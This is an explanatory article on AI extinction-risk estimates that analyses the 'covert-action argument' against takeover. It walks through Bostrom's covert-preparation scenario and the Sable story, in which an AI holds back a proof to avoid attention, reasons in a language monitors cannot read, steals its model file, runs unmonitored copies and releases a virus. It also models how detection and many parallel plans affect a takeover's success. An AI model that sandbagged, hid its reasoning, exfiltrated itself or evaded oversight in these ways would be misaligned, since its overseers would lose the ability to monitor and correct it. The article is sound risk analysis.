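# Why many estimates of AI extinction risk sit near 10 percent: the argument that large-scale action is hard to hide

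## What the estimates say and what they measure

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think the technology could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Many of them estimate the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, a figure nicknamed p(doom). Among people who take the danger seriously, many put it near 10 percent, while others say 50 percent or more.

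The covert-action argument is one of several explanations for why many estimates sit near 10 percent rather than higher. To kill or subdue eight billion people, a hostile AI would need to change the world on a large scale. Such changes take time and are hard to hide, so people would probably notice and stop them. Not everyone who says 10 percent has this argument in mind. How much it can explain depends on what the estimates measure, which differs from one estimate to another.

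### What counts as doom

"Doom" covers several outcomes. Extinction means the death of all humans. Disempowerment means the permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without extinction. Takeover is disempowerment that AI systems cause by seeking control themselves. The suspected cause is usually misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with what its developers and users intend. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for example if a terrorist used an obedient AI to design a plague, and some people include such cases in their p(doom). Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

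Estimates also depend on the deadline and on whether the speaker assumes that advanced AI will arrive. A hypothetical researcher who takes beliefs about timing from real experts can show how much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the survey's panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong human professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a tolerable cost. If that agreement ever comes, the experts gave a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039, which is about 20 percent overall. Suppose the researcher accepts this timing, thinks AGI would have a 25 percent chance of leading to disempowerment, and thinks everyone would die in 40 percent of those cases.

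The researcher puts the chance of disempowerment at 25 percent if AGI arrives. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that AGI arrives this century gives a 20 percent chance of disempowerment this century. Multiplying again by the 40 percent chance that disempowerment leads to extinction gives an 8 percent chance of extinction this century. The chance of extinction by 2039 is about 2 percent, even if disaster follows AGI immediately. All four figures reflect the same beliefs, and people could call any of them a p(doom) in conversation.

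The same person can give very different estimates for different outcomes. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20 percent. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI at nearly 50 percent. Lists of p(doom) figures tend to include only the second estimate.

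### What AI researchers answer

The most cited survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 its staff wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI venues the year before, using about 18,500 working addresses. They offered $50 and described the subject only vaguely in the invitation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 people, or 15 percent, responded.

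Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all of them also answered a more general question. For that one, they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then assign probabilities adding up to 100 percent to long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was the example of an extremely bad outcome.

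| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, once machines outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

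Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more.

None of the four questions is about extinction alone. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, counts this among its real weaknesses in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. She writes that the answers do not show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents' written comments suggest the share may be low. The answers therefore do not support the common statement that AI researchers put extinction at 5 percent. The figures are also ageing. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but Grace still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

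The means are about three times the medians on two of the three extinction questions because most answers are low and some are much higher. A probability cannot fall below zero, so answers can be far above 5 percent but not far below it. If ten respondents answer 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 80 percent, their median is 5 and their mean is 17.9. Without the two highest answers, the median is still 5 but the mean drops to about 6. The real answers had much the same shape. For the plain question about future AI advances, the standard deviation was 23 points, which is larger than the mean. On a scale that stops at zero, that can only happen with a long tail of high answers.

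The median and the mean are both valid summaries. The median is the middle answer, while the mean also reflects how high the more worried respondents' estimates are. But the survey does not show researchers' answers clustering at 10 percent. That figure is the median only on the question about failing to control AI, and it falls between the median and the mean on two of the four questions.

Small changes in wording moved the answers by about the difference between 5 and 10 percent. Failing to control AI systems is only one way AI advances could ruin humanity, so the question about that failure should get lower answers than the question that mentions no cause. It got higher answers in both 2022 and 2023. Different people answered the two versions, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the gap between the 2023 means is about 2.7 times its standard error. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes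 the outcome easier to picture. Asking people to divide 100 percent among several outcomes seems to have lowered the answers. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was only 9 percent, though that category is if anything wider than extinction and disempowerment.

AI Impacts found the same median of 5 percent among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who therefore had no cause to promote. This is evidence against the suspicion, raised by the low response rate, that the median is high because worried people were more likely to answer than calm people.

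### What forecasters answer

The Forecasting Research Institute put stricter questions to a smaller group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions, and 89 experts on various risks. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for money. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A post Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the median forecasts for AI, along with answers to a follow-up survey in which some of the same people were told to assume AGI by 2070.

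| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI extinction by 2100, follow-up group only | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The AI experts' figure falls from 12 percent to 3 percent when the outcome changes from catastrophe to extinction. It rises from 2 percent to 6 percent when they can assume AGI. The superforecasters' figure is more than thirteen times as high in the forecast that assumes AGI and runs to 2200 as in the one with no assumption. Some of that difference may arise because the follow-up question was about human extinction, without naming AI as the cause. The expert samples were also small, with about 30 people in the tournament and just over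 20 in the follow-up.

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of paid debate, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds. Part of the gap probably reflects who took part. A reader commenting on the announcement quotes the full study's finding that about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives AI risk a lot of attention, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Another points out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

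By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI progress. Equal accuracy on short-range questions does not show which group is right about 2100. The shared underestimate does matter for the extinction forecasts, because both groups gave higher odds of extinction when they assumed AGI. If AGI is arriving sooner than they expected in 2022, their own follow-up answers imply that their main forecasts were too low.

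The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer survey of a different panel from May and June 2026, covers catastrophe but not extinction. Assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Assuming rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median estimate was 10 percent by 2100, 5 percent by 2050 and 1 percent by 2030. The 10 percent figure therefore depends on a scenario that may not occur, and it is for an event that most of humanity could survive.

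Estimates above 10 percent are very common when catastrophe is defined loosely. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, reports a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. In that study, a catastrophic outcome could be a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms.

### What well-known people have said

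Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the strictest estimates near 10 percent. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he was responding to a colleague who had resigned and accused the company of recklessness. Hubinger wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Because his estimate is for extinction within ten years, it is a far stronger claim than a 10 percent chance of something terrible this century. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post in full, but a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, about six years before Hubinger's ten-year window ends.

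Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told CNN in August 2026 that his figure was 10 to 20 percent, according to Scribner. On the BBC in September, he called 10 percent a not unreasonable estimate and said that 1 percent would be silly. A Chinese report of that interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), adds that Hinton used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps within ten. His percentage has changed much less. It was about 10 in 2023 and has been 10 to 20 since 2024. The shorter timeline is compatible with a similar percentage if he thinks the same danger will come sooner, but a forecast of the danger arriving by a fixed date would have had to rise.

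Hinton's estimates also show how a cluster can form without new evidence. In June 2024 he put the risk above 50 percent based on his own impression, but gave 10 to 20 percent after taking other people's views into account. This is reasonable, but if many people do it, their estimates converge, and an outsider who counts them as separate opinions will see more agreement than there is.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a range of 10 to 25 percent. In September 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance "that things go really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Elon Musk has said around 20 percent. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gives a much higher figure of more than 80 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says more than 95 percent, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun,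 a pioneer of the field who founded AMI Labs, calls every such figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people now avoid percentages. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Lists of such names make poor samples. Shendruk prints a typical one with five people on it, two of them above 80 percent, but in the survey of AI authors, only one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 percent or more. People get onto these lists by stating a number in public and being either famous or startling. Researchers who find the question foolish seldom state a number, so the lists rarely include them.

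People who volunteer for forecasting surveys are also self-selected, though less obviously. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes from AI that can do all human work. In the much broader survey by Grace and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents gave a chance of 10 percent or more on a similar question.

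### Round numbers, and whether the cluster is real

Most of the figures that individuals give are multiples of five. People who estimate by gut feeling cannot tell 8 percent from 12, so they pick a familiar number nearby. People also use 10 percent to convey that the danger is serious. Hinton has explained his own figure by saying that nobody would get into a car if they heard that it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over. A speaker who believes that the danger is serious but less likely than not has few round numbers to choose from, because 1 percent sounds dismissive and 50 percent suggests even odds. Two people with quite different beliefs can therefore easily both say 10 percent.

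A more troubling possibility is that asking for a percentage produces the answer. In one study, researchers showed college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, estimates of extinction risk from AI came out nearly six orders of magnitude lower than when people answered the usual way, roughly the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million.

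AI Impacts doubts that the effect explains its own results. A respondent who really means 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5. Many respondents also entered 10 or 50, which are too high to be rounded versions of one in a million. And people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers than people who had not, which is odd if a little reflection on rare events would sharply lower the estimate. These are good reasons to doubt that experts would shift by a factor of a million, but they do not exclude a smaller shift, and nobody has yet run the test on experts to find out. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting below the institute's announcement, expected forecasters and experts to be less suggestible than the public. Another commenter replied that even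 a much weaker effect would leave their estimates far lower.

Estimates of AI extinction risk cluster loosely near 10 percent. When a wide range of AI researchers answer a question about extinction or something comparably bad, the median answer is 5 or 10 percent, and several prominent people who worry about the subject give a range that starts at 10. These estimates are similar in rough magnitude, but they don't all measure the probability of the same event. AI experts in the tournament gave 3 percent when asked strictly about extinction by 2100. The answers near 10 percent come mostly from questions that also count disempowerment or mass death short of extinction, or that assume something about how fast AI advances. Some of the gap between a person who says 10 percent and a person who says 50 therefore comes from their answering different questions.

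### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's figure has no basis in science or research. Hinton largely concedes the point. He told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess." He replied to Huang in an October interview with the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen (summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, 2026).

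Shendruk goes further, arguing that AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters have no record to draw on and averaging their hunches only produces another hunch. Rain forecasts, by contrast, draw on physics and a long record of weather, and the odds of dying in a plane crash draw on a century of flights. She cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which says that forecasters "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI experts are not reliable forecasters and that their answers change with the framing of the question.

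The usual reply is that decisions need some estimate, whether or not anybody writes it down. A government that rushes or restricts a technology is betting on how much harm it will do. AI Impacts prefers the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. The survey also showed that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny with confidence.

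The reply succeeds against the view that people should give no estimate at all, because people who lack grounds for saying 10 percent also lack grounds for treating the risk as zero. It gives much less support to any particular number. A legislature that would require safety tests at a risk of 10 percent would surely require them at 5 or 20 percent, so the difference matters little to that decision, and no survey so far could distinguish these figures anyway. The choice may well be different at 50 percent, because a risk that high could justify stopping development altogether. No record of past extinctions will settle whether 10 or 50 percent is closer, so the case for either has to rest on the reasons behind it.

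## The covert-action argument, premise by premise

The covert-action argument is a reply to the scenario in which an AI prepares a takeover in secret and people find out too late to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares built a detailed story around one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

### Hidden preparation, then an open strike

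Bostrom's scenario has four phases, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the takeover chapter. Researchers first build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The AI then does most of this work on its own, and its abilities quickly surpass those of people. In the third phase, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, and escapes from human control if it has to. In the last phase, overt implementation, it carries out its plan in the open and may begin by killing the people who could oppose it.

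Bostrom's AI is therefore already superintelligent when it makes its secret preparations. He lists six abilities that would help it take control, among them strategy, persuasion, hacking and technological research. He calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI with these superpowers would, almost by definition, be able to hide from everyone else even if they worked together to find it. Anyone who expects people to catch it must either doubt that an AI will be that far ahead when it makes its attempt, or think that some of the physical work is slow and visible however clever the planner.

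*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists three premises behind the danger of a takeover: an AI's intelligence does not determine its goals, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources, and a superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to control everything on Earth. The covert-action argument is an objection to the third premise only. The computer scientist Ernest Davis also disputed that premise, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. He doubted that more intelligence must bring much more power. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be to people what people are to mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant to a mouse, since an elephant's much larger brain has not given it human-like power over the world. The covert-action argument is more specific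 than Davis's because it is about one obstacle, the difficulty of hiding large-scale action.

Yudkowsky and Soares belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* predicts that a superintelligent adversary "will make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively". Such an adversary could also pursue many takeover plans at once, and only one would have to work.

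In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable starts hiding long before it is superintelligent. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 processors to attack hard mathematical problems. During the run, Sable's reasoning drifts into an internal language that the company's monitors cannot interpret. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was still unsolved when the book came out, but holds back because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants." AI in Context quotes that line from the book in the notes on its video version of the story.

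Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers. Copies of Sable begin to coordinate, steal the file that contains the model, and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 processors elsewhere. Over the next two months, a smaller public version earns money from freelance work and scams, befriends lonely people, and seeks access to biology laboratories. Within another three months, Sable is sabotaging rival AI developers. A virus it designed then escapes from an institute in San Francisco. The infection feels like a mild cold and causes cancer about a month later. The police arrest a researcher, who says he was trying to make a beneficial virus.

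Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead. Every available processor is running the smaller version of Sable, because it can design a personal treatment for each patient. Robots take over the jobs of the dead. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns how to make itself smarter without changing its goals. It quickly becomes superintelligent and develops molecular factories in about a week, and what it builds with them wipes out humanity.

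Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the Sable story as a forecast. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they point out that a story made of individually plausible choices soon becomes very unlikely as a whole, and claim only that many different paths lead to the same end. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* they add that they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" version. They also find it plausible that Galvanic could tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would take the story from the overnight run almost straight to superintelligence. A flaw in Sable's plan is therefore a weak objection to their argument. The covert-action argument is potentially stronger because it concerns a difficulty that all such plans would share.

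### The argument in five steps

1. Takeover or extinction requires large-scale change in the world.
2. Change on that scale takes time.
3. It leaves traces, and people detect them before the point of no return, the moment after which they can no longer stop the attempt even if they know about it.
4. People then respond, and their response succeeds.
5. So even a misaligned AI that tries to take over will probably fail.

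Step 1 is clearly true of the outcome, but the argument needs large-scale activity before the point of no return, when people could still respond. An engineered plague, for example, could have enormous effects, yet a small team in one laboratory might be able to prepare it, and the public would notice little until after its release.

The main reason to expect bigger preparations is that AI depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. An AI that killed everyone too early would eventually lose the machines it runs on, so it would first need a replacement workforce. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, faces this constraint. It needs a virus that lets it choose whom to save, and factories produce humanoid robots as people die. The same reasoning does not apply to an AI whose goals do not require its own survival, or to a terrorist with an obedient AI.

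Self-replication is another difficulty for step 1. MIRI thinks people underestimate how few doublings it takes for something undetectable to become ubiquitous. Sable's molecular factories can double in as little as an hour, and at that rate one gram would become more than a thousand tonnes in 30 hours. If such machines are possible, and an AI could make the first few unnoticed, the large-scale part of the plan would last only a day or so.

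Step 2 is about execution time, the time from the start of an attempt to the point of no return. Fast thinking would not remove every delay. MIRI describes a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, which gives each about two hundred years of thought a week. Even MIRI accepts that their technology would not necessarily advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time, though it expects the scientists to find ways to need fewer experiments.

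Execution time can also be much shorter than the time it takes for everyone to die. Sable's story lasts more than three years, but people may have lost their chance to stop Sable in the first year. By then they relied on its copies for cancer treatment, and switching those copies off would have meant letting patients die.

For step 3 to hold, people must notice the activity and also recognise it as an AI acting against them. People in the Sable story notice a great deal, but Kraus (2025), in a review of the book titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that they never draw the right conclusion. Intelligence agencies spot Sable's advanced cyberattacks but always blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an autonomous AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds this unrealistic today and even less believable in a future where AI has reached Sable's level.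 Kraus also suggests that cheap language models could watch for malice by continuously reading a more advanced AI's memories, outputs and emails.

This is a good objection to the story as written, because investigators in a world full of capable AI systems would surely suspect AI. But they would also have to work out which AI was responsible, and rule out the person who appears to be controlling it, before the point of no return.

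Step 4 could fail even if everyone knew the truth. MIRI argues that a cautious company might halt its own project while a reckless competitor continued, and that governments might hesitate to shut down services their economies depended on. People could also try hard to stop the AI and fail.

The argument for step 5 needs all four earlier steps to hold. Someone who is 90 percent sure of step 1, and 90 percent sure of each of steps 2 to 4 if the ones before it hold, should be only about 66 percent sure that all four hold (0.9⁴ = 0.656). That person should be at least that sure that the attempt will fail, since it could also fail for some other reason, such as a blunder by the AI.

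The argument also applies to some routes to disaster better than others. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes AI that destroys humanity rapidly from AI that gradually gains control by accumulating power and resources. The gradual route might involve nothing secret to discover.

### Other reasons to expect survival

Some people arrive at a low estimate because they think superintelligence is impossible, which requires no view on whether an AI could act unnoticed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* agrees with MIRI that many people believe this and greatly underrate the risk as a result. The covert-action argument does not assume that superintelligence is impossible, so it could still hold no matter how much evidence there is that machines will outthink people.

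The pace of progress matters to the argument because it affects how strong an AI is when it attempts a takeover and what else exists at the time. In the same discussion, a critic of MIRI's essay considers a world in which AIs near human level exist for three years before any are obviously superintelligent. The critic judges takeover about three times less likely in that world, which would already contain many capable AIs when the first superintelligence appeared. This figure is one person's judgement, given without a calculation.

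Another source of optimism is the belief that alignment will work. If developers can reliably give AI systems the aims they intend, no misaligned AI will attempt a takeover and nobody will need to catch one. The covert-action argument assumes that alignment has failed. Kraus first asks how hard alignment is, then separately whether a misaligned AI would succeed. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* considers only the second question. It assumes that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AIs that work together to overthrow them, and concludes that humanity would be in trouble.

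In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025. Gowers's main argument then was that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants in the first place. By October 2026 he had come to see his earlier arguments as ones that occur to people when they first think about the issue, and that others had worked out replies to long before.

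Gowers had by then joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced just after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers joined despite being unsure about the risk. He writes that he is no expert, does not know how worried he ought to be, and until recently worried more about climate change. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day and found it better than he had expected, but he is still too uncertain to recommend any particular view to his readers. He does think the stakes are high enough that more people should think about the risk. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

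The covert-action argument also differs from the claim that people can always pull the plug. An older NZ Herald article on fears about AI made that claim: "We still control this technology. We can unplug it." Unplugging is one kind of response, so this is a confident version of step 4. It assumes that people know which machine to unplug, that they can reach it, and that no copy is running elsewhere. Even if Galvanic had switched off every computer it owned, Sable's stolen copy would have kept working.

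MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" for advanced AI. By its description, they would have to identify the developers, track the hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and settle in advance who gives the order to shut down. The covert-action argument requires somewhat less. People might stop an attempt by arresting its human helpers, closing a laboratory or cutting off stolen computing power, and they would have several chances if the attempt took a long time to carry out.

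### A simple timing model

A small calculation shows how execution time, detection and response interact. The numbers are illustrative and not based on evidence about real AI systems.

Let *T* be the execution time in months, and let *L* be the response lag, meaning the number of months people need to stop an attempt once they have detected it. Detection is only useful if it comes in the first *T* − *L* months. Suppose that people detect a continuing attempt at a constant rate of *d* per month. The chance that they have still not detected it after *T* − *L* months, so that detection comes too late, is

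exp(−*d*(*T* − *L*))

where exp is the exponential function. With *d* = 0.1, people have a chance of slightly under one in ten of detecting the attempt in any given month, and would take ten months on average. If the attempt takes 24 months and the response takes 3, they have 21 months in which detection is useful. The chance that it comes too late is exp(−2.1), or about 12 percent.

That would also be the AI's chance of success if a timely response always worked. Let *r* be the probability that it works. The AI then succeeds if detection comes too late, or if detection is timely but the response fails, so its chance of success is

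0.12 + 0.88 × (1 − *r*)

The top row of the table gives the results for three values of *r*. The other rows change one assumption each.

| Assumptions | Response always works (*r* = 1) | Works 80% of the time (*r* = 0.8) | Works half the time (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.1, *T* = 24, *L* = 3 | 12% | 30% | 56% |
| Detection rate doubled to 0.2 | 1.5% | 21% | 51% |
| Execution time cut to 6 months | 74% | 79% | 87% |

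Detecting an AI's attempt protects people only if their response works. Doubling the detection rate cuts the AI's chance of success from 12 percent to 1.5 percent when the response is certain to work, but only from 56 to 51 percent when it works half the time. With a response that works half the time, half of the attempts would succeed even if people detected every one on its first day. Someone who is confident that an AI could not hide, but has no view about how people would respond, therefore has little reason to expect the attempt to fail.

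In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that delaying a system like Sable would help only if people used the time to change direction. Their examples include requiring DNA synthesis laboratories to check that they are not making anything dangerous, and making the internet much more secure. In the model, such measures would lengthen *T* by closing off quick routes, or raise *d* by leaving an AI fewer places to hide.

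The model also helps to locate the disagreement over Sable. If the point of no return in the story comes after three years, an AI facing the detection rate in the top row would have only about a 4 percent chance of avoiding timely detection. Kraus complains that nobody in the story suspects an AI, which in the model means that *d* is set close to zero. But if the point of no return comes after one year, when people have come to depend on Sable for medicine, the chance is 41 percent, and the story depends far less on luck.

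A constant detection rate is the least realistic part of the model. Activity is easier to notice as it grows, but an AI could start with the work that is easy to hide and leave the conspicuous work for the end. Once the remaining work would take less time than the response lag, detection no longer matters. Bostrom's open phase would begin at about that point. People could detect nearly every attempt but detect most of them too late, so the detection rate during the early, hidden work is a better guide to safety than the model's average rate.

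The model also assumes a single plan, while MIRI expects a superintelligence to try many at once. Suppose an AI runs five plans, each like the one in the top row, and people always stop a plan when they respond in time. If discovering one plan reveals nothing about the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 48 percent, four times the chance for a single plan. If discovering any plan exposes the AI behind them, five plans leave five times as many traces, and the chance of avoiding timely detection falls to about 3 in 100,000. The benefit of running many plans therefore depends on whether the AI can keep them separate.

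## How much of the gap between 10 and 50 percent the argument explains

People who say 10 percent seldom explain which obstacles to disaster they are counting on. An estimate that gives each part its own probability makes it easier to see how much the covert-action argument could contribute. Joseph Carlsmith made one in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

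Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. In the table, which paraphrases his six premises, "capable agents" means systems of this kind. All six premises concern the period up to 2070.

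| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises are true |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build capable agents | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Agents that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than agents that would not, and still look attractive enough to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed agents seek power in ways that together do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
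| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

By an existential catastrophe Carlsmith means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. People could live through one, so his estimate is for a wider outcome than extinction. Multiplying the six probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

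or about 5 percent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent. He did not revise the separate premises, so the note does not show which of them he had come to find more likely.

He asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. The lowest and highest inputs he finds reasonable give results of about 1 and about 40 percent, and his own best guess varies between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. His estimate is therefore more useful for showing how its parts combine than for determining how large the risk is.

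### Where the difficulty of hiding comes in

The covert-action argument applies mainly to premise 5, which Carlsmith discusses under the heading "Correction". By this he means people noticing that an AI is seeking power and preventing it. Some corrections would be easy, such as a laboratory shutting down an AI that it sees trying to open a Bitcoin wallet. An AI that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to remove.

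Carlsmith expects monitoring in many of the places a power-seeking AI would need, including banks, factories and computing clusters. He adds that research and manufacturing can require "significant—and hence, quite noticeable—infrastructure". This is the argument that large-scale action is hard to hide, but secrecy is only one of the eleven factors he lists. Others include how well the AI can hack the defences of its time, how much computing power it can get, and whether it can control robots or pay people to work for it. Its opponents might also have capable AI systems.

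His 60 percent chance that premise 5 is false covers all of this. He gives only a general reason, which is that a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than disempowering everyone. He also thinks that a world with that much damage would be in serious trouble, and that people might or might not respond well.

Premise 5 applies only after premise 4 has come true, and people would hardly overlook a trillion dollars of damage. They might still blame the wrong culprit, but much of premise 5 depends on whether they can respond well enough. Early detection matters more for premise 4. Carlsmith's first reason for doubting premise 4 is that he expects a good number of warning shots, which are harmful but survivable incidents that alert people to a larger danger. If damage still reached the scale of premise 4, people would have seen those warnings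 and failed to act on them adequately.

### Changing the probabilities

Premises 1 and 2 were forecasts in 2021, and both have now largely come true. In September 2026, a year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien described an Anthropic model, Mythos, that can hack at the level of a nation state. They also described groups of OpenAI's agents that got onto the internet, coordinated to acquire resources, and broke into other companies' systems. Every row of the next table except the first therefore treats both premises as certain.

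| Values used | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six values from 2021 | 5% |
| Premises 1 and 2 certain, the rest unchanged | 10% |
| Premise 5 certain as well | 25% |
| Premises 4 and 5 both certain | 38% |
| Premise 5 certain, premise 3 raised from 40% to 81% | 50% |
| Premises 3 and 4 certain, premise 5 left at 40% | 38% |

If the first two premises are taken as true, Carlsmith's other values give about 10 percent, the figure the covert-action argument is supposed to explain. Someone who thinks an AI could always turn a trillion-dollar disaster into complete control would set premise 5 to 1 and get about 25 percent. On these numbers, the argument can account for a factor of 2.5 out of the factor of 5 between 10 and 50 percent.

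Even a factor of 2.5 overstates the effect of the covert-action argument, because it attributes every obstacle under premise 5 to that argument. Someone convinced that an AI could hide anything it liked might still think that rival AIs and strong computer security could defeat it. That person might raise premise 5 to 70 percent, which would bring the total to only 17 percent. The argument could also account for some of the doubt about premise 4, since early detection might prevent the trillion-dollar damage. But setting premises 4 and 5 both to 1 gives a total of 38 percent, still below 50.

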